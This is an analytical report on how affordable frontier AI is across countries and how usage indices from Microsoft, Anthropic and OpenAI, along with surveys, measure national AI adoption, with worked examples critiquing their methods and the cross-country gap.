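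Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, takes 50 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens to the record at each one. It reads the whole record at each step, from 10,000 tokens at the first to 108,000 at the last, for a total of 2.95 million. At Astra's price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $29.50, not counting anything the model writes. A single question about the same 10,000 tokens costs 10 cents.

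If the price of tokens then fell by 90%, the agent's task would cost $2.95, almost 30 times as much as the single question before the price cut. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently read. If they charged a tenth of the normal price for it, the task would cost about $3.90 at Astra's current price. That is more than half of a day's average income in India and less than 2% of a day's average income in the United States.

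Agents can hand parts of a task to other agents, which use tokens of their own, and OpenAI charges for the work of these "delegated workers" in the same way as for the main agent's. Faster answers also cost more. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode uses a subscriber's allowance at eight times the normal rate, and the $500 Pro plan is the only individual plan that includes it. Falling token prices therefore help most with tasks that people were already doing, while the newest and most valuable kinds of work can become more expensive.

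### The phone and the connection

A 750-word reply in a text chat takes up only a few kilobytes, so the cost of the connection barely matters to someone who already has a phone and a data plan. It matters more for voice, images and files, and most to people without a smartphone.

Someone who buys a phone only to use AI could pay more for the phone and data than for the subscription. If the phone costs $100 and lasts three years, and data costs $3 a month, the two cost about $69 a year. That is 2.8% of income per head in India, where a Go subscription costs 2.2%, and 3.6% in Nigeria. Few people buy a phone only to use AI, so this is close to the highest cost one could fairly attribute to AI.

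Singh has said that OpenAI is working on products for cheap Android phones, on voice, and on Hindi and India's regional languages. These would help people who want to chat. But Codex, one of the two places where Plus subscribers can use Astra, is mainly for people working at a computer, which costs several times as much as a cheap phone.

### Whether free plans have solved affordability

The case that people who don't pay have access to frontier AI is stronger than it was a year ago. Anyone with a phone in a supported country can now send Luna unlimited everyday messages, ask it to think for longer about a hard question, search the web and upload some files, all without paying. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, only paying customers could use it. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users and faster growth in parts of Latin America, Africa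 and Oceania than elsewhere. A student in Accra who wants an explanation of photosynthesis or help with a job application probably loses little by not paying.

Free plans have largely removed price as an obstacle to using AI at all, but they have not lowered the price of frontier access. They also limit features that people need for longer work, such as file uploads and data analysis. Some governments have bought subscriptions for students or teachers, which suggests that they consider the free plans insufficient.

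Companies can also withdraw their free plans. Advertising now helps pay for these plans in some countries, and most advertisers pay less to reach a user in India than one in the United States. If serving free users becomes more expensive, companies may lower usage limits first in the countries where they earn the least from those users.

A free chat plan doesn't help an organisation that needs the API. Suppose a clinic wants Astra to read a 10,000-token record for each of 200 patients a day. The input alone costs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year, which is about 9% of an average income in Boston and almost four average incomes in Lagos. The Lagos clinic could use a cheaper or open-weight model, which may be good enough for summarising records. But if it needs to spot a rare diagnosis that only the strongest model catches, it has to pay the $7,300.

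## How usage indices and surveys count AI users by country

Prices and lists of supported countries show who could use AI, but not who does. Nobody can directly observe AI use across a whole country. Microsoft can see activity on Windows computers, OpenAI and Anthropic can see activity on ChatGPT and Claude, and survey organisations can ask people about their use. Each must then make assumptions to estimate a national figure, and these are usually least reliable for poor countries.

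### Microsoft's AI User Share

The AI User Share is Microsoft's estimate of the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8% for the world and 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country, according to อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), a Thai news agency. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 33.0% for the United States.

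Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They work at Microsoft, and their formula multiplies three numbers:

AI User Share = % of Microsoft users who use AI × % of population with a computer × mobile scaling factor

The first number comes from telemetry, the records of activity that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless their users opt out. Microsoft looks for visits to 19 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, its own Copilot, the image generator Midjourney, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice. Anyone who visits one of them even once counts as a user, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

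Microsoft ignores anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded computer activity of any kind in a month. Otherwise, someone who does almost everything on a phone and turns on a laptop twice a month would look like a person who doesn't use AI.

In parts of Europe most users opt out of telemetry. If a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the global one:

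estimate = global figure × (1 − r) + country figure × r

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average. If 50% of a country's observed users use AI, compared with 25% worldwide, and people there opt in half as often as the average, the estimate is 37.5%. The formula pulls estimates towards the global average, which makes them less erratic but can hide real differences between countries.

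For the second number, Microsoft counts the active Windows devices in a country, scales the count up to include other brands of PC and tablet, and divides by the working-age population. It then rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two countries have 2 and 82 devices per 100 people, a country with 10 gets 0.19 (0.9 × 8/80 + 0.1). Microsoft then treats the country as if 19% of its people had a computer, although with 10 devices per 100 people the share is probably 10% at most. Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 so that countries with few computers would not get unrealistically low estimates.

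The third number adds phones, which Microsoft's data hardly covers. Microsoft takes the ratio of phone to computer web traffic in each country from StatCounter, a web analytics firm, and assumes the same ratio holds for AI. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its region's average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead.

Here is how the steps combine in an invented country where 15% of the observed Windows users use AI and the device figure is 0.2:

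- Users on computers: 15% × 0.2 = 3% of the population.
- Users on phones, if phones carry four times as much web traffic as computers: 3% × 4 = 12%.
- People who use both: 3% × 12% = 0.36%.
- AI User Share: 3% + 12% − 0.36% = 14.6%.

About four-fifths of this estimate comes from general web traffic, which doesn't measure AI use on phones. The third step also assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. They probably are more likely, so the estimate is somewhat too high, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. The error could be larger in rich countries. If the same 25% of people use AI on both computers and phones, the true figure is 25%, but the formula gives 43.75%.

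Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists internet penetration among the corrections, but the published method uses it only in a separate version of the index. That version divides the AI User Share by the share of people who are online, using figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. This raises Zambia's figure from 12% to 34%.

Microsoft makes a separate estimate only for countries with at least 2 million people and enough traffic. In the 2025 table, 36 of the 147 economies have a regional average instead. Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, has the same figure, 8.71%, as Ghana, Mali, Niger and eight other West African countries, so the table gives almost no information specific to Nigeria. Dividing a regional average by a national figure for internet access can also give implausible results. According to the table,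 66% of Ugandans who are online use AI, a higher share than in the United Arab Emirates.

Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". They saw exceptionally high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as support for the index. But in their table, Sri Lanka's figure is 6.2%, less than half of India's 14.2%.

Microsoft's world figure of 18.8% is probably too low. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so it implies about a billion users across all 19 products. In August 2026 OpenAI counted more than a billion users of ChatGPT alone. Some of them are outside that age range, and some may have more than one account. But Microsoft's total also includes users of DeepSeek and other chatbots in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT.

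### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

Anthropic's index (AUI) compares how much a country uses Claude with the size of its population:

AUI = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) calculates a country's usage index by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. India's index is 0.27, so its share of use is 27% of its share of working-age people. The report uses a random sample of one million conversations that people on the Free and Pro plans had with Claude between 4 and 11 August 2025, located by IP address. It excludes conversations that Anthropic's systems flagged as possible violations of its rules and those that appeared to come through a VPN.

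An index of 1 appears to mean average use among countries that have Claude, not average use worldwide. The United States had 21.6% of the conversations and an index of 3.62, which implies that it had 6.0% of the population in the calculation. The roughly 220 million working-age Americans are 6.0% of 3.7 billion people, but the world's working-age population is 5.3 billion. The difference is roughly the working-age population of the places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, mostly China. Measured against the whole world, the US index would be about 5.2.

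To protect privacy, Anthropic filters out countries with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 accounts. Its rankings include only countries with at least 200 conversations. By chance alone, a count of 200 can easily be 14% too high or too low, and a count of 15 can be off by half. A country with an index of 1 needs about 740,000 working-age people to reach 200 conversations, and one with Nigeria's index of 0.2 needs 3.7 million. The rankings are therefore most likely to leave out small, poor countries.

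The sample consists of conversations rather than people, so one programmer who starts fifty conversations a week counts as much as fifty people who start one each. The index therefore combines how many people use Claude with how much each person uses it, and a few heavy users may produce a high score. The index is also relative, so no country's score would change if everyone in the world used Claude twice as much.

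### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI's public data series, Signals, ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per head. It counts messages from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, but leaves out accounts that organisations manage and messages that software sends through the API. If a German firm moves 5,000 employees from their own Plus subscriptions to company accounts, Germany's reported messages per head will fall even if they use ChatGPT as much as before.

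OpenAI's August 2026 release ranks 144 countries but does not give the number of messages per head. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most places in the second quarter of 2026, but their ranks don't show how much more people there used ChatGPT. If the countries in 40th, 41st and 42nd place sent 3.00, 2.99 and 2.98 messages per head, the 42nd could overtake the other two by sending 1% more. The country in first place could double its messages without changing rank. OpenAI calls this measure per-capita adoption, but because it is based on messages, a country can rise in the ranking without gaining users.

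Other Signals figures are easier to interpret because they are shares of a country's messages. Worldwide, 7.8% of messages involved images or other media, and in Brazil and Colombia more than one in ten did. The age figures are less reliable because they cover only people who told ChatGPT their age.

### Website visits

Researchers who don't work for an AI company can use estimates of website traffic. For the World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), Yan Liu and He Wang used data from Semrush, a marketing firm that estimates visits to websites. They found that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of the traffic to generative AI sites, and low-income countries for less than 1%.

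The World Bank's country ranking divides visits to ChatGPT's site by the number of internet users. Misra and colleagues criticise this because it ignores the third of the world's population without reliable internet access. If 30% of a country's people are online and a fifth of them use ChatGPT, the adoption rate is 20% of internet users but 6% of the population. Website visits also exclude use of ChatGPT's phone app.

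Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. St Kitts and Nevis has about 47,000 people, so a few hundred who visit ChatGPT many times a day could put it near the top. Misra and colleagues work for Microsoft, which has a competing index, but they are probably right about this.

### Household surveys

Surveys can cover phones, computers and every AI product at once, since they simply ask people. Their results depend heavily on the wording, the population and the period. Three American figures from 2025 show the range:

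- The Pew Research Center found that 34% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT.
- Gallup found that 40% of US employees had used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from about 20% in 2023.
- Microsoft's estimate was that 26% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used AI.

All three could be right. Pew surveyed retired people, who use ChatGPT less, but it also counted anyone who had tried it once and given up. The share of people who have ever used something rarely falls, so it is a poor measure of whether people are losing interest.

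Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks people aged 16 to 74 whether they have used generative AI tools in the past three months. In 2025, 32.7% had. Denmark had the highest rate in the EU, at 48.4%, while Italy had 19.9%. But Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 are almost the same for both countries, at 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy.

Misra and colleagues describe Denmark as underperforming for its income, and suggest that public opinion or regulation could explain this. The survey suggests that Danes use AI a great deal and that Microsoft's method misses it. If many Danes opt out of telemetry, the correction for low opt-in rates would pull Denmark's figure towards the global average. Misra and colleagues do not give opt-in rates for each country, so this is hard to check. Eurostat's figures are probably the better guide to differences between European countries,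 because its surveys ask comparable questions in each one.

Surveys are less reliable when they only reach people who are already online. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, the highest rate in the world. Another report put usage in Kenya at 8.7%, close to Microsoft's earlier estimate of 7.8%.

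Part of the gap arises because the 97.5% figure covers only internet users. Microsoft's tables imply that about 36% of Kenyans are online, so 97.5% of them would be 35% of the whole population, which is still four times 8.7%. Some of the remaining gap may arise because people who take surveys on their phones are probably keener on technology than other internet users. Microsoft could also be missing a lot of use in Kenya, where few people have a Windows computer. The true share is probably between 9% and 35%, a range too wide to be much use in planning a government training programme.

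### China and Russia

Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age people in China who use AI rose from 8% to 20%, or more than 195 million people, after DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025. This count includes children and older people, but they can't account for most of the difference.

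Microsoft has limited telemetry in China and extrapolates to phones by its usual method. The 19 products it tracks include DeepSeek and two other large Chinese chatbots, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen. They don't include Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the country, so Microsoft counts someone who uses only Doubao as a non-user.

Russia's figure is 7.6%, less than half that of Argentina, which has about the same income per head. Russians may use AI less, but Misra and colleagues warn that their data for Russia is limited too. The Anthropic index has no figure for China or Russia because Anthropic does not offer Claude there, and map readers can easily mistake these blanks for zero use.

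### AI inside messaging apps, and shared phones

Many people use AI without visiting a chatbot's website. Meta, for example, has built its assistant into WhatsApp, and said in May 2025 that a billion people a month used the assistant across its apps. Microsoft's index includes the assistant's own site, Meta.ai, but not AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Signals and the Anthropic index also miss this use because they cover only their own companies' products.

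Usage indices that leave out AI assistants inside WhatsApp probably give figures that are too low for countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya, where people rely on WhatsApp for much of what they do online. A survey can include this use if it mentions WhatsApp by name, but people who don't think of the assistant as AI may still answer no.

Shared phones cause a different error. If four people in a household share a phone and one ChatGPT account, and together send 20 messages a week, a count of accounts gives one user instead of four. The number of messages per person is still correct, at five. Sharing therefore distorts Signals and the Anthropic index less than it distorts adoption rates based on accounts or devices. A survey that questions each household member separately would count all four users.

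### Seychelles

In the data Anthropic released in January 2026, Claude use in Seychelles, a group of islands with about 120,000 people, appears many times higher than in any comparable country. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) concludes that most of this use plausibly came from people elsewhere, through VPNs or proxies. Three months before that data was collected, Seychelles had a usage index between 0.37 and 0.85.

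Seychelles has about 85,000 people of working age, so in a sample of one million conversations an index of 1 corresponds to about 23 conversations. Its earlier placing must have been based on 20 or fewer. If Anthropic's system wrongly assigned about 160 conversations to Seychelles, the country's index would match that of Israel, which was the highest in August 2025.

Anthropic tries to remove VPN traffic but depends on an outside firm to recognise it. Errors may arise because companies register blocks of internet addresses in Seychelles and lease them to customers elsewhere. Cloud Innovation, a company registered there, holds about six million addresses, or about fifty per resident. If the firm that locates users goes by where an address is registered, a user in Asia may be counted in Seychelles. Studies of how use varies with income should leave Seychelles out.

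Abuse can distort the figures for larger places too. Appel and colleagues found that a notable share of usage in Utah, which ranked second among American states, might have come from coordinated abuse, although their checks suggested that this did not explain the state's high rank.

### Six countries on two indices

The table compares Microsoft's 2025 estimates with Anthropic's index for August 2025. Because the two use different units, it also expresses each figure as a multiple of the US figure. It omits Signals because ranks can't be converted into multiples.

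| Country | AI User Share | Multiple of US | Anthropic index | Multiple of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 2.2 | 4.57 | 1.3 |
| France | 40.9% | 1.6 | 1.94 | 0.5 |
| Israel | 33.9% | 1.3 | 7.00 | 1.9 |
| United States | 26.3% | 1.0 | 3.62 | 1.0 |
| India | 14.2% | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Nigeria | 8.7% | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

India's rate is about half the American rate on Microsoft's index but only 7% of the American rate on Anthropic's. If Microsoft is right about adoption, the average Indian AI user has about a seventh as many conversations with Claude as the average American user (0.07 ÷ 0.5). Indian users may use AI less often, but many may also use ChatGPT, which is very popular in India, instead of Claude. Anthropic's index can't separate these explanations, so it is a poor measure of AI use wherever a rival chatbot dominates.

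France is ahead of the United States on Microsoft's index, which counts use of the French chatbot Mistral, and far behind it on Anthropic's, which doesn't. Israel ranks above the United States on Anthropic's index but below it on Microsoft's. It has a large software industry, and software is the most common use of Claude, at 36% of conversations. A country with many programmers will therefore do better on Anthropic's index than on one that counts everyone who has visited a chatbot.

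Nigeria's row is the least informative because Microsoft's figure for the country is the West African average. Singapore is well ahead of the United States on both indices, so its high use probably does not depend on the method of measurement.

### Why none of these figures measures frontier use

Microsoft's index counts a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe once in three months as one user, the same as an engineer who works with Astra all day. Signals gives each of their messages equal weight, whichever model answers it. Surveys usually ask whether people have used AI but not which model they used, which many people would not know.

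The Anthropic index comes closest to measuring access to frontier AI, since it measures how much people use one frontier developer's products. But it does not distinguish between models, so a free user's chat with Sonnet counts as much as a Pro subscriber's chat with Opus. It also leaves out firms' use of the API and the Max plan, which includes Fable. If all the programmers in a country moved from Pro to Max to use a stronger model, the country's index would fall.

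## Whether the gap between countries is growing, and what explains it

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have each updated their figures several times, so their data can be used to check whether countries with low use are catching up. Microsoft says the gap between rich and poor countries is widening, and Anthropic found that Claude use had become slightly more concentrated in the leading countries, but OpenAI says the gap is closing. Much of the disagreement comes from how each company measures the gap.

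### Microsoft's gap in points and as a ratio

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North and a Global South. According to อินโฟเควสท์, the North consists of wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and the South covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. Microsoft published its latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reports the averages for the two groups. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

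| Period | North | South | World | Gap in points | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The adoption gap between North and South grew by more than a quarter in about a year in percentage points, while the ratio between their adoption rates hardly changed. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", and in May 2026 Microsoft wrote that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That is true in percentage points, since the North had gained 2.8 and the South 1.3. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. Over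 the whole period in the table, it grew by 26% and 24%.

A growing gap in percentage points is normal at this stage, even between countries that will eventually reach the same level of adoption. Suppose adoption in two countries follows the same path of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 75%, with the second country always a year behind the first. The gap grows from 5 points to 10 and then 20, while the ratio stays at 2. The gap then holds at 20 points before falling to 15, as the first country has fewer people left to adopt. The figures so far would look much the same whether the South were on a path like this or going to level off at 25%.

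The gap in points measures how many more people in every hundred use AI in the North than in the South. The ratio is more useful for comparing growth, and it suggests that AI use is growing only slightly more slowly in the South. The gap can also be expressed in time. At the past year's pace of about 3 points, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present rate.

Microsoft's averages also imply that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people. On that basis, the South has roughly 680 million AI users and the North 310 million. The South added about 130 million users over the year, twice as many as the North did.

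The North's average also depends on a few countries that grew quickly. South Korea rose 15 points in a year, to 40.6%. It has about 3% of the North's working-age population but accounts for about a twelfth of the North's gain.

### Anthropic's Gini coefficient and top-20 share

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Gini coefficient for Claude use per head across countries rose slightly, and the top 20 countries' share of per-head use rose from 45% to 48% (Anthropic, 2026).

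A Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every country has the same use per head, to nearly 1, where one country has all of it:

Gini = average difference between two countries ÷ (2 × average use)

The average difference covers all pairs of countries, counted in both orders, and includes each country paired with itself. If three countries have per-head use of 1, 2 and 6, the average difference is 20/9 and the average use is 3, so the Gini is 0.37. If all three double their use, the gap between the top and the bottom grows from 5 to 10, but the Gini stays at 0.37. The Gini therefore measures relative differences, like Microsoft's ratio and unlike its gap in points. The rise in Anthropic's Gini is evidence that countries are moving apart in relative terms, which Microsoft's figures hardly show.

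Anthropic calculates the top-20 share by adding up the per-head usage figures of all countries and finding how much of the sum belongs to the top 20. This is easy to mistake for the share of Claude conversations that take place in those countries. Each country counts once whatever its population, so Singapore, with an index of 4.57 in August 2025, adds 17 times as much to the sum as India, with 0.27. If the list had 120 countries, a share of 45% would mean that the average country in the top 20 used Claude 4.1 times as much per head as the average country outside it, and a share of 48% would mean 4.6 times as much.

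A measure that gives tiny countries the same weight as large ones is sensitive to errors like the one in Seychelles. Suppose the top 20 have an average index of 3.5, for a total of 70, and the sum for all countries is 156. If wrongly located users lifted one small country from 0.5 to Israel's level of 7, that country would displace one with an index of, say, 2 from the top 20, and the top 20's share would rise from 45% to 46.2%. That is more than a third of the increase Anthropic reported. The reported increase is too small to show much on its own. Later comparisons will be harder because Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling for its June report.

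### OpenAI's rank changes

OpenAI bases its claim that the gap between countries is closing on changes in rank between the first and second quarters of 2026, but rank changes can't show this. A ranking of 144 countries always runs from 1 to 144, so the distance between first and last place can't shrink, and every place Peru gains is lost by some other country.

The countries that rose most are not the poorest. The World Bank classes two of the top three, Uruguay and Costa Rica, as high-income. OpenAI also describes Oceania as catching up, and that region includes Australia, where Microsoft put adoption at 39.5% in the first quarter.

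OpenAI says that use increased faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere. But the gap between countries can widen even if use grows faster in low-use countries. If a country that sends 1 message per head increases its use by 20%, and one that sends 10 increases its use by 10%, the gap widens from 9 messages to 9.8. OpenAI could settle the question for ChatGPT by publishing messages per head.

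By mid-2026, the gap in adoption between countries appears to have grown in absolute terms but stayed almost unchanged in relative terms. The gap in use of the strongest models may have changed differently.

### When American states will be level

Within the United States, Claude use has become more even across states. The top five states' share of per-person use fell from 30% in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) projected in January that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years if the trend continued. With three more months of data, the projection rose to five to nine years.

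Such projections are fragile because they depend on how the decline is assumed to continue. The top ten states' share fell from 40% to 38% between November and February. If all fifty states had equal use per head, the top ten would have 20%, so their excess over an equal share fell from 20 points to 18, or by a tenth, in one quarter. That excess would take about seven years to drop below one point if it kept falling by a tenth each quarter, but would disappear in a little over two years if it kept falling by two points each quarter.

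Rounding alone makes a large difference. A published fall from 40% to 38% could be from 39.5% to 38.5% or from 40.5% to 37.5%. Assuming a constant percentage fall, the first gives about 14 years and the second about four and a half.

The states may also never reach equal usage. Appel and colleagues found that states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude systematically more, and there is no reason to expect Mississippi to have as many programmers per person as Washington. A projection for countries would be even less reliable, because they don't share a currency, a main language and the same list of available models, as American states do.

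### Electricity, internet and skills

Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South to limited access to electricity, internet and digital skills. It published the share of people in each group who have each of them, along with the AI User Share for the first quarter of 2026:

| Share of people who | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
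| have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Electricity access explains little of the gap by itself, since nearly nine in ten people in the South have it. Internet access and skills matter more. For every 100 people with basic digital skills, there are 39 AI users in the North and 32 in the South. If the share of people with these skills were as high in the South as in the North, and the South still had 32 AI users per 100 skilled people, its AI User Share would be 22.4% instead of 15.4%. That would close 7 of the 12.1 percentage points between the two groups.

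This probably overstates the benefit of connecting people. Those who are still offline are often older, poorer or less able to read than those already online, and might use AI less once connected. Part of the link also comes from how the index is constructed, since a country with few computers gets a low AI User Share almost automatically, even if its people use AI heavily in other ways.

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak management, data and institutions to the list of obstacles. These would hold back a ministry or firm even if all its staff had laptops and subscriptions.

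### Income

Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head tends to have about 0.7% more Claude use per head. GDP per head in the United States is 32 times that in India, and 32 to the power of 0.7 is about 11, so this relationship predicts that Americans use Claude about 11 times as much per head as Indians. In August 2025 the actual figure was 13 times.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that income differences matter most among poorer countries, with the gap widening sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000.

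The main objection is that the link between income and AI use weakens among countries with similar incomes. Israel's income per head is about a fifth higher than France's, which should give it about 12% more Claude use, but it has 3.6 times as much. Microsoft's figures show the same pattern for AI in general. In the first quarter of 2026, Spain had an AI User Share of 44.2% and Italy 30.2%, although Italy is slightly richer. The United States, with more than twice Spain's income per head, had 31.3%.

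The link between income and AI use inevitably weakens somewhat among countries with similar incomes. A 30-fold difference in income can outweigh almost everything else, but a large software industry or a popular local chatbot matters more when incomes differ by only a fifth. Income therefore helps explain why Norway uses more AI than Niger, but it is nearly useless for ranking the countries of Europe.

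The rule also doesn't explain growth over time. If India's income per head grows by 6% in a year, the rule predicts about 4% more use. Adoption across the South grew by about 24% in a year, so most of the growth must have come from something else, such as better models, free plans or people hearing about chatbots from friends.

### The kind of work people do

Rich countries also have more jobs for which AI is useful. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) measured this for 141 countries by calculating each country's exposure:

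national exposure = sum over occupations of (share of workers × exposure of the occupation)

The occupation scores come from researchers at the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. They asked 1,640 workers to judge how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues combined the scores with employment data for 40 groups of occupations. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored highest at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scored lowest at 0.14.

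They also tested whether exposure predicts national AI use. The table shows how much of the variation between countries each set of predictors explains. Income is gross national income per head, adjusted for local prices.

| Predictors | Claude use per head | ChatGPT rank | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 77% | 81% | 61% |
| White-collar share of jobs | 79% | 83% | 65% |
| Income | 84% | 87% | 60% |
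| White-collar share and income | 86% | 91% | 67% |
| All three | 86% | 91% | 67% |

Exposure predicts use well by itself but adds almost nothing to the other two predictors, because all three largely measure the same thing. White-collar share alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure, since the most exposed occupations are nearly all office jobs. A government that knows how many of its workers are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks, and how much they earn, would learn little more about AI use from an exposure score.

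Comparing the United States and India shows how hard it is to choose between the explanations. White-collar jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States and 14% in India. In the model that uses white-collar share and income, the difference in jobs is associated with about 3.4 times as much Claude use and the difference in income with a little over 4 times as much, which together make about 14 times. The model that uses exposure alone predicts 13 times. Both predictions are close to the actual figure, but they explain it differently. The split between jobs and income in the first model is also uncertain, because the margin of error for white-collar jobs runs from about 2 times to 6 times.

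The United Arab Emirates fits the exposure explanation badly. It has the highest AI User Share in the world, but its exposure score of 0.28 is about the same as Brazil's.

Murugan and colleagues had no suitable employment data for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia. They also had to assume that an occupation is equally exposed everywhere. Their method treats a clerk who works from paper files in a district office in Bihar as being as exposed as a clerk in Boston whose files are all digital, so it probably overstates exposure in poorer countries. The 40 occupation groups are also broad, and one includes both lawyers and musicians.

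### Language

Models perform worse in languages that are scarce online. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated how much this reduces AI use. They sorted languages by how much text a large web dataset contains in each, and labelled each country according to its dominant language. Countries whose dominant languages have little text in the dataset, such as Ethiopia and Cambodia, had an average AI User Share of 9.9% in 2025, compared with 21.3% in other countries.

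Most of these countries are also poor. To separate language from poverty, Misra and colleagues controlled for GDP per head, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, and gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. This reduced the difference in adoption from 11.4 points to 2.1. If language explains the rest, it accounts for a little under a fifth of the raw difference, and adoption in these countries would be about 12.1% instead of 10% without the language disadvantage.

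The estimate is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 4% to 38% higher adoption, and two of the four statistical methods Misra and colleagues tried gave results that could not be distinguished from zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. If Microsoft assigns two West African countries the same regional average, the AI User Share also can't show a language effect between them.

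Labelling each country by one language can also put similar countries in different groups. Benin and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource countries and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one, although French is the official language of all three and many people in each speak something else at home. Misra and colleagues found similar or larger effects when they classified countries in other ways, so these labels may make the estimate too low.

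Researchers found no significant change in the language gap between 2024 and 2025. Microsoft has since argued that better language skills are speeding up adoption in Asia. Adoption was 43% higher in South Korea and 34% higher in Japan in the first quarter of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Microsoft points out that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. On one difficult benchmark, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English.

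The timing suggests a link, but GPT-5 improved in many ways at once. Use also grew by about a quarter in El Salvador and Russia, where most people speak languages that earlier models already handled well. It grew by 31% in Iran, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all leave the country off their lists of supported countries. Korean and Japanese have far more text online than Amharic or Chichewa, so progress in South Korea is weak evidence about what will happen in Ethiopia or Malawi.

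### Lack of access or lack of suitable work

Cheaper connections, lower prices and better language support should raise AI use where people can't get access, but will do much less where people's work gives them little reason to use it. National averages don't always show which of these causes explains low use.

If 40% of white-collar workers and 10% of other workers used AI in every country, 28% of workers would use it in the United States, where 61% are white-collar (0.61 × 40% + 0.39 × 10%), and 14% in India, where 14% are (0.14 × 40% + 0.86 × 10%). Microsoft's estimates for 2025 were 26% and 14%. The difference in adoption could therefore come entirely from the mix of jobs, with Indian and American office workers equally likely to use AI. However, the 40% and 10% rates are invented, so the calculation doesn't show that the mix of jobs is the actual cause.

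The mix of jobs may explain much of the gap between India and the United States in who uses AI at all, but less of the gap in Claude use. Even if only white-collar workers used Claude, and used it equally in both countries, the mix of jobs would make American use per head about 4.4 times India's, or somewhat more because fewer working-age Indians have a job. The actual gap was 13 times. Something else must account for the remaining factor of two or three. Price is an obvious candidate, since Claude Pro costs about a tenth of an average Indian income. Another possible reason is that many Indians who might have used Claude use ChatGPT instead.

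Fan and Nguyen (2026), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, used Claude data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in different occupations. They found that in developing economies virtually all of the value came from a small group of professionals. This could be because few people there have jobs in which Claude saves much labour cost. But a lack of access would explain it equally well, because these professionals are also the people most likely to have a laptop, a fast connection, good English and a bank card that works abroad.

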